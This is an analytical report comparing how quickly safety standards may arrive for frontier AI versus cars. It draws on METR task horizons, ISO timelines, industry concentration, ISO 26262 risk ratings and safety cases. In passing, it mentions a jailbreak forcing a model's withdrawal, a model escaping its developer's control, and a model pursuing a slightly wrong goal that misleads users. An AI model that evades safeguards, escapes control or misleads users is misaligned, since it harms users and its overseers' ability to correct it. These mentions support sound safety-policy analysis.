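Counting releases doesn't show how much each model improves on the last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the task horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how each model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. If the curve predicts a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people two hours, the model's 50% horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

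*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at roughly 3.6 months after METR's November 2026 update.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its growth during a standards project is:

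*growth = 2^(length of project ÷ doubling time)*

| Doubling time | Growth over ISO's 36-month track | Growth over ISO's 18-month track |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 35-fold | about 6-fold |
| 4 months | about 500-fold | about 23-fold |
| 3.6 months | about 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

So even on ISO's fastest track, experts would start drafting for one kind of model and publish for another.

These figures are extrapolated from a trend, not measured. According to Faisal, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 500-fold increase would bring that to roughly ten years of work, and nobody has a set of ten-year tasks to test models on. Over the car industry's nine years, a four-month doubling time gives 134-million-fold growth, which mainly shows that the formula should not be used over such a long period.

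The starting point is uncertain too. Before its November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

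Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him on the length of the horizon. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at work was a few hours at most, not a week. But the same data show that the horizon grew fast. The agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at these low success rates must have doubled in less than seven months.

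The 35-fold figure is therefore much easier to defend than the 500-fold one, and it is still large enough to cause trouble for a standards committee. Neither figure applies to everything a model does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

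### Whether fast releases postpone the standard

Fast releases could delay a committee by making its evidence out of date. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon and does not measure every model. After the update of 8 May 2026, its tracker still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April. Experts who want to base a standard on tests of current models may have results only for older ones. They may also have to reopen agreed text when a new kind of model appears.

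But much of ISO's timetable, such as a 12-week vote, does not depend on the product. Most of the lag for cars also seems to have come before the ISO project began, and fast releases could shorten that part by exposing problems sooner.

Formal work on standards for frontier AI started about a year and a half sooner after ChatGPT's release than the work on AI in cars started after Autopilot's. If fast releases strongly postponed standards, we would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, since it compares only two cases. Governments have also given far more attention to frontier AI than they gave to driver assistance in 2015, which could have hidden a delay caused by fast releases. Still, the record so far gives no reason to add years to the calendar forecast because releases are faster.

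Rapid change in a technology probably affects what a standard contains more than when it is published. The committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 published it without detailed requirements, which would have gone out of date soonest.

### Cars run on updated software too

The comparison has so far measured car generations by changes in hardware, which may be the wrong measure for a lag that concerns machine learning. Carmakers now send new driving software to cars wirelessly, years after selling them.

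Tesla switched on Autopilot's main driving features with a software update, a year after it began building the necessary sensors into its cars in October 2014. It then introduced three new generations of the Autopilot computer, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. By that count the standard was about three generations late, and the number would be much higher if we counted major software updates. The car industry's lag was therefore more than one or two generations, at least for the component the standard covers.

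Software updates can be very fast. TTNews' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* reports that Martin Resch, who heads Leapmotor's international business in Germany, was driving one of its cars on the Autobahn when the driver-assistance system braked sharply and jolted the car to the side. He emailed the engineers in Hangzhou before going into a meeting, and by the time he came out they had sent the car an update.

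This is one executive's anecdote, and it is somewhat worrying, because an engineer who fixes a braking fault in the time a meeting takes has little time to check what else the change affects. Stephen Dyer of AlixPartners, cited by TechSpot, attributes the speed of Chinese makers partly to their willingness to skip full validation if necessary.

### How quickly a late standard can take effect

Publication does not protect anybody until companies change their products. What matters to users is therefore a longer period:

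*time until users are protected = standards lag + time to change the products in use*

That last step is slow for car hardware. Carmakers shape body panels and plastic parts with dies and moulds, and McKinsey's *Automotive product development* describes making these tools as a slow and expensive part of any new vehicle. Nissan's chief financial officer, Jérémie Papin, told reporters that the roughly 12 months between the digital model and physical production cannot be shortened, according to TechSpot.

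Some makers can change hardware faster. According to Farm Equipment, the Chinese company Chery gave its Omoda 5 new steering, brakes, vibration dampers and tyres for the European market in under two months. Riccardo Tonelli, who led the work, estimated that other carmakers would need well over a year. In S&P Global's *China Speed and OEM responsiveness in crash performance and repairability*, an interview with the crash-testing organisation Thatcham Research describes changes that makers now introduce within weeks or months, especially changes that do not affect the car's structure.

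But new parts normally go only into new cars. The average vehicle on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). IBISWorld's *Average age of vehicle fleet in the US* estimates 13.0 years for 2026. At that rate, a hardware rule for new cars would take more than a decade to reach half the vehicles on the road. Adding a nine-year standards lag brings the total delay to about twenty years.

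When a frontier model runs in its developer's data centres, the developer can change it for all users at once. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. No carmaker could take a car model off the road that quickly. So even if the frontier standard took the full nine years, it could cover the products in use about a decade sooner than a rule on car hardware.

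There are three limits to this advantage:

- Withdrawing a model is much easier than making it meet a standard. A developer can add a filter for dangerous requests in days, but a rule about which data to train on may require training a new model.
- Developers cannot recall *open-weight* models, whose internal parameters anybody can download. On Epoch's index, the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored within one point of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in June 2026, seven months after Google released it. A late standard would not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.
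- Cars share the advantage where the problem is in the software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and it made the change with an over-the-air update.

The advantage over cars is therefore largest for hosted models and for safeguards that developers can add after training. It is much smaller for driving software, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

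### Processes age more slowly than thresholds

How much fast releases harm a late standard depends on what it requires. Requirements that name a test or a number go out of date quickly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the new set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. If a committee had started a 36-month project that January with a pass mark based on those tasks, the mark would have been of little use before the experts finished a working draft.

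The AI Act contains a number of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took slightly fewer operations to train. Yet it scored about the same as GPT-5, which Epoch speculatively estimates took almost seven times as much computing. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the threshold no longer separates models of GPT-5's ability from weaker ones.

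Rules about process stay relevant longer. The EU code requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. About half of the rise in Epoch's index since GPT-4 has come after the code's publication, but this requirement makes as much sense for the newest models as it did for GPT-4. A standard can also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best current methods, and leave the specific tests to a list that experts revise every few months.

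A company can follow a good process standard and still release a dangerous model. A process standard also gives outsiders less to check, and interviewees have warned that even a certificate may lose value as the model changes. A committee that avoids thresholds because they go out of date quickly will publish sooner, but readers still won't know how safe a model has to be.

### Which way the forecast moves

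Fast releases barely change the forecast of January 2032 for a standard comparable to ISO/PAS 8800. They probably mean that a process standard will arrive slightly sooner than the car lag predicts, since it can appear before the technology settles, and that thresholds, which the car industry hasn't agreed on either, will take longer than the car lag predicts.

Counted in product generations, the delay in car safety standards underestimates the delay for frontier AI. A car goes through one or two redesigns in nine years. At the rate seen so far, OpenAI would release four to eight numbered flagships in that time, and about 67 models would set new records, one every seven weeks. The difference is smaller for car software updated over the air, which also went through more than two generations before its standard arrived.

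The car record overestimates how long it takes to protect users of hosted models, since developers can apply a new rule to all hosted models within days or months. But it underestimates the time for open-weight models, because downloaded copies do not wear out as old cars do.

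## Do standards come sooner when few firms build the product?

Fewer companies build frontier models than build cars, and a committee with few companies is not reliably faster at setting a standard. Both points weaken the usual argument that the car delay is too short a forecast for AI because the few carmakers can agree more easily than the many companies in AI.

### Counting the companies

Most AI companies build products on somebody else's model, but a standard on frontier risks would mainly concern the developers of the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, and its *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the longest list, that of signatories to the EU's code.

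| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Carmakers that sell over a million vehicles a year (Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai, General Motors, Ford, Stellantis, Honda, Nissan, Renault, Suzuki, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, BYD, Geely, Chery) | at least 16 |
| Suppliers of driver-assistance or self-driving technology (Mobileye, Bosch, Valeo, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Huawei, Horizon Robotics, Momenta) | at least 8 |
| Operators of driverless taxis open to the public (Waymo, Zoox, Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide) | at least 5 |
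| Leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI) | 5 |
| Leading AI firms in China, according to Epoch AI | 6 |
| Signatories of the EU code, including xAI, which signed only the safety chapter | 22 |

The car figures are minimums because we counted only well-known companies. Even without counting suppliers, there are more large carmakers than leading AI developers. Only the driverless taxi industry is about as concentrated as frontier AI.

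Some of the 22 signatories are small companies rather than frontier developers, and the Commission calls the providers covered by the safety chapter a "small number". Some large developers, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed. The number of signatories has fallen since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories.

Other criteria also give small numbers. In an earlier search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI focused on seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. That list lacks Anthropic, so seven is only a rough count. Laws tend to cover the same few companies because they define frontier models partly by the computing used in training. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a vetoed California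 bill would have cost over $100 million to train at the time. California's current law uses the same threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it probably covers fewer companies than signed the EU code.

Many more companies are involved if we include those that use the models. About 190 organisations signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That code, which also covers companies that deploy generative AI, has almost nine times as many signatories as the code for model developers. Models can also affect people who never use them, for example by helping somebody carry out a cyberattack. The small number of developers matters less as more of these groups take part in a standard.

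### Countries vote, companies object

Only national delegations vote in ISO and IEC, and each has one vote, however large its country's industry is. Their joint AI committee has 45 participating members and 25 observers (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). If all 45 participating members vote on an enquiry draft, at least 16 must oppose it to deny it the required two-thirds majority. The 16 carmakers in the table have their headquarters in seven countries, while the eleven leading AI developers belong to companies from only two, the United States and China. AI developers therefore start with fewer friendly delegations.

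Big technology companies can get round this by placing staff on several national committees and so influencing several votes, according to some of the 50 experts on AI standards whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed. The interviewees included people who write standards. Because these people have an interest in more standards, it was sensible to also interview people from competing organisations and people in government and business who use standards. One interviewee complained that some standards writers see an ISO standard as the answer to every problem.

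A company can also slow a draft without winning any votes, because ISO's definition of consensus requires that no important part of the concerned interests maintains sustained opposition. If a standard applies to only five companies, it is hard to argue that any one of them is unimportant, so each has more power to obstruct than it would in a larger industry.

Large numbers of participants also slow a committee by giving it more to read. In September 2025, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the European committee had received more than 1,300 comments on its risk management draft and more than 1,100 on its quality management draft. The quality management draft became EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted ten months later. The risk management draft was still in public enquiry after more than a year. A thousand comments are evidently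 a lot of work, but both drafts received at least that many, so the number of comments doesn't explain why one took so much longer than the other.

Newcomers can delay a committee more than comments do. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that many people could not attend regularly, and that new members reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed. One estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. That is as long as ISO's shortest track, so a newcomer could spend a whole project learning how to take part. ETUC reports that the ISO and IEC committee surveyed its members on how they bring in new people, after a proposal from Canada.

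Legitimacy is a good reason to put up with a slower process. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares possible groups for writing frontier standards and rates the current ISO and IEC membership low on responsiveness but high on legitimacy. A small group of like-minded governments gets the opposite ratings. These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off is plausible. A group that leaves out its likely critics will finish sooner, and the critics will have less reason to accept the result.

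### How commercial conflict delays a standard

The best statistical evidence on what slows a standards committee comes from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. The data cover 1993 to 2003, when the internet turned from a research network into a commercial one.

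To measure how much money was at stake in each committee, Simcoe calculated what share of the email domains on its mailing list over the previous year ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio, where suits are business people and beards are academics. A higher share suggests that more participants have products to protect.

Commercial committees might also be slow because they work on harder technology. To separate the two causes, Simcoe used the fact that IETF committees publish some documents as standards and others only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that the IETF does not endorse. If a rising commercial share delays standards and leaves the other documents alone, conflict is the likely cause:

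*delay from conflict = effect of commercial share on standards − effect of commercial share on other documents*

Simcoe (June 2010 manuscript) estimated this difference at 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial share. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds 234 days, or almost eight months, to the time a typical standard took. Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to agreement. His other methods of comparing the two kinds of document gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, so the total increase could be between five months and a year.

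The delay was longest for standards close to the applications people use, where innovation was fastest and companies had the most to lose. It was also three to six months longer for proposals from universities and non-profits. Simcoe suggests that they had less to offer in return for support. A company can license a patent on generous terms or give way in another committee, which a professor with a single proposal cannot do.

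These results concern what participants have at stake, not how the number of companies affects the delay. Simcoe's mathematical model does cover the number of participants, and it gives little support to the idea that fewer companies agree sooner. In the model, each committee member proposes its own technology, and the committee adopts one only when every member accepts it. Members hold out because their own proposal might still win. Each member has a 20% chance of winning in a committee of five equal members but only a 2% chance in a committee of 50, so members of the larger committee have less to gain by holding out. Adding a member can shorten or lengthen the delay in the model, but the wasteful part of the delay disappears when the committee is very large.

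The result is harder to apply to frontier AI because a developer can sell a model without any common safety standard. Internet companies needed a common standard for their products to communicate, and they fought over which one to adopt. A frontier developer may prefer to have no standard if compliance is expensive. It would then benefit from delay itself, which would make the conflict worse than at the IETF. Simcoe thinks his findings could also apply to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but says the conflict there may lead to poor compliance or competing standards instead of delay.

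Even a delay of a full year would be small compared with the car industry's nine-year lag. Simcoe measures delay from the first draft, so conflict in a committee cannot explain the years before the ISO/PAS 8800 project began. Conflict over whether to start the project might.

A neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can also limit the delay. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model consensus as a war of attrition, in which the side that can wait longest wins, and find that such a party can improve the outcome. The EU code's independent drafters had a similar role, since companies could comment but not veto. The safety chapter took nine months, according to the drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

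### What a study of fairness says about frontier standards

Roberts and Ziosi asked their interviewees specifically about making language models fair. Standards experts know the problem of fairness well from older AI systems. If a program sorts job applicants, an auditor can compare how often it selects men and women. A language model produces text for thousands of purposes, so there is often no single rate to compare. Most existing standards on bias are designed for the older kind of system.

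Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under the American "four-fifths rule", selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An ISO and IEC report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy, which avoids the moral question. Some interviewees doubted that standards bodies, which settle disputes on technical grounds, could deal with such questions.

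Few companies were reportedly using international AI standards, though ISO/IEC 42001 was one of the exceptions. Companies were overwhelmed by overlapping documents from industry groups and government institutes. Certification might give them a reason to choose a standard, but developers change their models so often that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after it is issued. Certifying the developer's organisation may work better, because its procedures change less often than its models.

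Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar formal bodies should not try to standardise the frontier. They recommend that these bodies take on well-established problems, which they call "trailing-edge" issues, and write general standards on process and management. They would leave the detailed specifications to faster organisations. These could include MLCommons, an industry group that publishes tests for AI models, and the AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models.

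They considered two alternatives. The first was to let new organisations replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet after ISO's own attempt found little support. They rejected this because safety standards, unlike internet standards, usually need outside pressure, which formal bodies are better placed to provide. The second was to use ISO's faster procedures more often, which they thought would weaken the consensus and still be too slow.

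Roberts and Ziosi's case concerns fairness rather than catastrophic risk, and they do not claim that it is representative. Disagreement over values is probably a smaller obstacle for frontier risks, since hardly any government wants a chatbot to help people build biological weapons. The technical work may be harder, because researchers have studied bias in simpler systems for years but have far less experience measuring whether a model could escape its developer's control. The findings on slow procedures and limited participation are more likely to apply to frontier risks, because they do not depend on the subject.

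### Why carmakers join and some AI developers don't

According to Roberts and Ziosi, several advanced AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how, since their models work without a shared standard. Other technology companies were very active. One interviewee contrasted people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

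Carmakers have had much longer than AI developers to get used to standards committees. Yates and Murphy trace voluntary standard setting by committee to the engineering societies of the late 19th century, and American carmakers began agreeing on common parts in the early 20th. They had reason to, because a supplier that sells the same kind of part to ten carmakers would rather meet one specification than ten, and the carmakers get cheaper parts.

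Powerful customers also help safety standards spread. A large carmaker can refuse to buy a braking system unless the supplier shows that it meets ISO 26262. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI has fewer customers with this kind of power, because companies in every industry buy the same general-purpose models. If a bank asks OpenAI for a certificate, OpenAI can refuse because it doesn't depend on that bank's business.

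Some of this may be changing. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, and *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined an EU group on implementing the code of practice. The group first met in January 2026. Both moves fit the interviewees' remark that such developers prefer faster organisations to formal standards bodies. The American project on frontier risks, INCITS 594202x, will be a better test of whether they are willing to do the slower work of a formal body.

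### Quick agreements between a few developers

Frontier developers can agree on a text quickly when they want to. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles for responsible AI in December 2026, about two months after negotiations began, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The company safety frameworks also came out quickly.

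Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by December the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. These standards will be company rules, and outsiders will have no right to object to them.

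*Incumbent Advantage*, in the opinion newsletter AI Central, criticizes the accord for being only 308 words long and using "should" throughout. It also argues that all the signatories already had such controls. If Congress later turned the accord into law, smaller competitors would have to build what the signatories already have. The newsletter's claim that the signatories planned this is speculation, and the December dates partly answer its complaint about missing deadlines, but the text is certainly weak. The French group CeSIA similarly said that the Paris Call for AI Safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

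The car lag therefore overestimates the delay for pledges and company frameworks, which a few developers can write without involving their critics. For a consensus standard, the small number of developers is no reason to change the forecast of January 2032. The developers' weak incentive to take part could delay the standard, and if Simcoe's estimates apply here, a commercial fight in the committee would add months, or at most about a year. A delay of that length is well within the uncertainty of the car lag, but at OpenAI's recent pace a year is almost a product generation.

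## Are crashes easier to write standards for than frontier AI harms?

It is easier to write standards for car crashes than for most of the harms people fear from frontier AI. Engineers agree on what counts as harm in a crash, how to measure car use, and which roads and weather a car has to cope with. They have no such agreement for a model that anybody can use for almost anything. Without a way to measure a risk, a committee can still write process standards, which tell developers how to manage it, but can't set a tested limit on it. The nine-year lag for cars is therefore a fair guide to the delay for process standards, but too short for limits.

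### What a car standard can take for granted

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, defines harm as "a physical injury or damage to the health of persons" (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). Damage to property, including the car itself, doesn't count.

Engineers describe a hazard, or potential source of harm, as something the vehicle does, such as braking, accelerating or steering when it should not. This keeps the list of hazards short. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US government, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) needed only eight safety goals for a whole braking system with antilock brakes and stability control. They derived 198 detailed requirements from those goals.

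The list also stays much the same when the technology changes. A car that brakes for no reason is equally dangerous whether a sensor has failed or a neural network has mistaken a shadow for a lorry. ISO 26262 covers the failed sensor and ISO 21448 covers the mistaken network, but ISO 21448 recommends rating both with concepts from ISO 26262, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of AI-based driving. When machine learning arrived, the car committees had to deal with new causes of crashes but did not have to redefine what counts as a crash.

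The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated car may drive, limits what the developer must test. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo notes that none of its cities gets significant snow, so it doesn't yet have to show that its cars are safe in a blizzard. Without such limits, Schildbach warns, the number of requirements for an automated vehicle could become infinite. Ullrich and colleagues suggest narrowing a system's scope when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

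### Rating unintended full braking on a motorway

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales, which Schildbach summarises:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure, meaning how often the car is in the situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability, meaning whether an average driver could still avoid the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

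If none of the ratings is zero, engineers add them up:

*total = severity + exposure + controllability*

A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A. With a lower total, or a zero on any scale, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway brakes fully for no reason, with another car one second (33 metres) behind it. Drivers use motorways all the time, so exposure is E4. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and both cars brake at 9 m/s², they collide at a speed difference of about 49 km/h. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes how engineers can estimate severity from crash statistics and the change in speed that a collision causes. This crash could kill somebody in either car, so the cautious severity rating is S3. The driver behind has no time to avoid the crash, so controllability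 is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives the event ASIL D.

With a two-second gap, the same driver would stop in time. An engineer who thinks most drivers keep that gap might choose C2, which gives a total of 9 and ASIL C. Both answers are defensible, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under ASIL C.

Schildbach gives a target of at most ten dangerous random hardware failures in a billion hours for ASIL D, and at most 100 for ASIL C. Software has no equivalent number in normal development, because its errors come from wrong specifications or coding mistakes rather than random wear. The standard mainly controls how developers write and check software.

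Engineers can make these judgements fairly consistently. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 rated cases from industry, and the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time. Agreement was probably easier because all the cases concerned the same malfunction and the engineers were checking existing ratings rather than making their own. Nine leading language models did badly on the same ratings. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on integrity levels, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Misjudged controllability was a major cause of the errors. The scales evidently work because the people using them share a lot of experience.

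### How many miles without a death

The rating determines how much care a hazard deserves, but it does not measure how safe the finished car is. The obvious way to measure that is to drive the car and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take.

Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *r* is the chance of a death on any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, we need enough miles that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

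*(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

The table gives this result with three variations. The second and third rows apply Kalra and Paddock's formulas to new cases. The last column uses their assumption of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
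| Death rate no higher than human drivers', no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, but with one death in the test | 435 million | about 20 years |
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers' (77 reported per 100 million miles), no injuries in the test | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| The fleet's own death rate to within 20%, if it is as high as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | about 400 years |

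Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in roughly its first six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such estimates used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a test that allows for zero to ten fatal crashes. That objection applies to the 8.8 billion miles but not to the 275 million, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution.

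Ten years later, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March and were adding more than four million a week. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million around the start of July. This still doesn't settle the death rate, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its comparison leaves out freeways, which the national average of 1.09 includes. But serious injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers on the same kinds of road would have had about 50.

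These are the company's own numbers, though they draw on crash reports that US regulators require. They also cover successive versions of the driving system. Schildbach points out that a strict statistical test would require the system to stay unchanged throughout, and no company will freeze its driving software for years.

Even deaths and injuries are hard to measure when they are rare. Waymo had to carry the public for years to collect enough evidence on serious injuries. But nobody had to argue about what to count, since the mile was an accepted unit of exposure and human drivers were an obvious baseline.

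### The same two steps for a frontier model

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to help break into a hospital's computers and lock its patient records. An assessor can at least guess at the severity. If the hospital has to cancel urgent operations, patients may die, so S3 seems right. But S3 is the top of the scale, so one death gets the same rating as ten thousand. If the criminals steal a billion dollars from a bank instead, the rating is S0 because nobody is injured, and the event gets no integrity level.

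*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares other definitions of harm that frontier AI researchers have tried. One group defines catastrophic harm as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", while another considers a broader range of hazards, such as a model's ability to help make weapons. A definition limited to catastrophes leaves out psychological harm to users, for example from a model that agrees with everything they say.

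Exposure is harder to rate because it has no agreed unit. If 100 of a model's 100 million users are criminals and the model helps ten of them succeed, its failure rate is one in ten million users but one in ten criminals. Counting conversations, hours or attempted attacks would give other rates, and each unit is reasonable for some purpose.

When rating controllability, ISO 26262 can assume an average driver with standard training, but the controllability of a cyberattack on a hospital depends on the hospital's own staff and systems. The hospital may have good backups and a security team, or a part-time technician and software that nobody has updated for years. The developer of the AI model doesn't know which, and has no influence over it.

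If we keep S3 and let the other two ratings vary from 1 to their maximums, the total lies between 5 and 10. That range covers everything from ordinary quality management to ASIL D, so a developer would learn nothing from the rating.

RAND's calculation seems to work better for frontier AI than for cars. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one conversation in a million gives an attacker serious help, a developer needs about three million test conversations without such a failure. Software can run these tests much faster than any fleet can drive 275 million miles, but somebody still has to judge which answers would have seriously helped an attacker.

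However, the formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one failure does not affect the next. This is tolerable for miles driven but fits attacks on a model poorly, because attackers search for weak points, repeat what works and tell others. Three million harmless test conversations therefore provide little evidence about the first one in which somebody finds a new way around the safeguards.

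The calculation also lacks a baseline like the human driver. A natural candidate is what the attacker could have done without the model, using search engines, textbooks and other models. Researchers can measure this by giving the same task to people with and without the model. But the baseline shifts whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model, so a dangerous model looks harmless if enough other dangerous models are available.

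A general-purpose model also has no operational design domain. Its developer can prohibit certain uses in the terms of service, but users can still try them, whereas Waymo can program its cars not to leave the mapped area. Narrowing a model's scope, as Ullrich and colleagues suggest for cars, would remove much of what customers pay for.

### Safety cases with no standard behind them

A developer can still make a safety case for a risk that nobody can measure. UL 4600 requires this kind of structured argument for autonomous vehicles. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

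It is hard for a frontier AI developer to know when its safety case is good enough. Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves "how much safety assurance is enough".

They tried to calculate the confidence that a developer could have in one small part of a safety case, an argument that a model would not help with cyberattacks. It has seven components, and all of them must be true. If they are independent, the developer multiplies the confidence in each:

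*0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95*

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer therefore has to be about 99.3% confident in every component. By the same arithmetic, a full safety case with 70 components would require about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues suspect this would be very hard, especially where a component is a judgement about the future.

If several separate arguments support the same claim, the claim can still stand if one of them fails, so the developer needs less confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues also propose replacing the panel of experts who estimate the probabilities with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

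A developer could instead make a weaker claim, for example that the probability of a cyberattack causing more than a certain amount of damage or number of deaths is below a certain percentage. A standard with a tested limit would have to specify these numbers. Governments have counted road deaths for decades, so a committee writing a car standard can start from that data.

According to Feakins and colleagues, an earlier problem is that nobody has settled which hazards belong in the safety case. They give the example of a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal. It might count as a hazard as soon as it misleads one user, or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and it is unclear who should decide. The risk calculation also fails if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, because even a tiny probability of it then makes the risk infinite and no model could pass.

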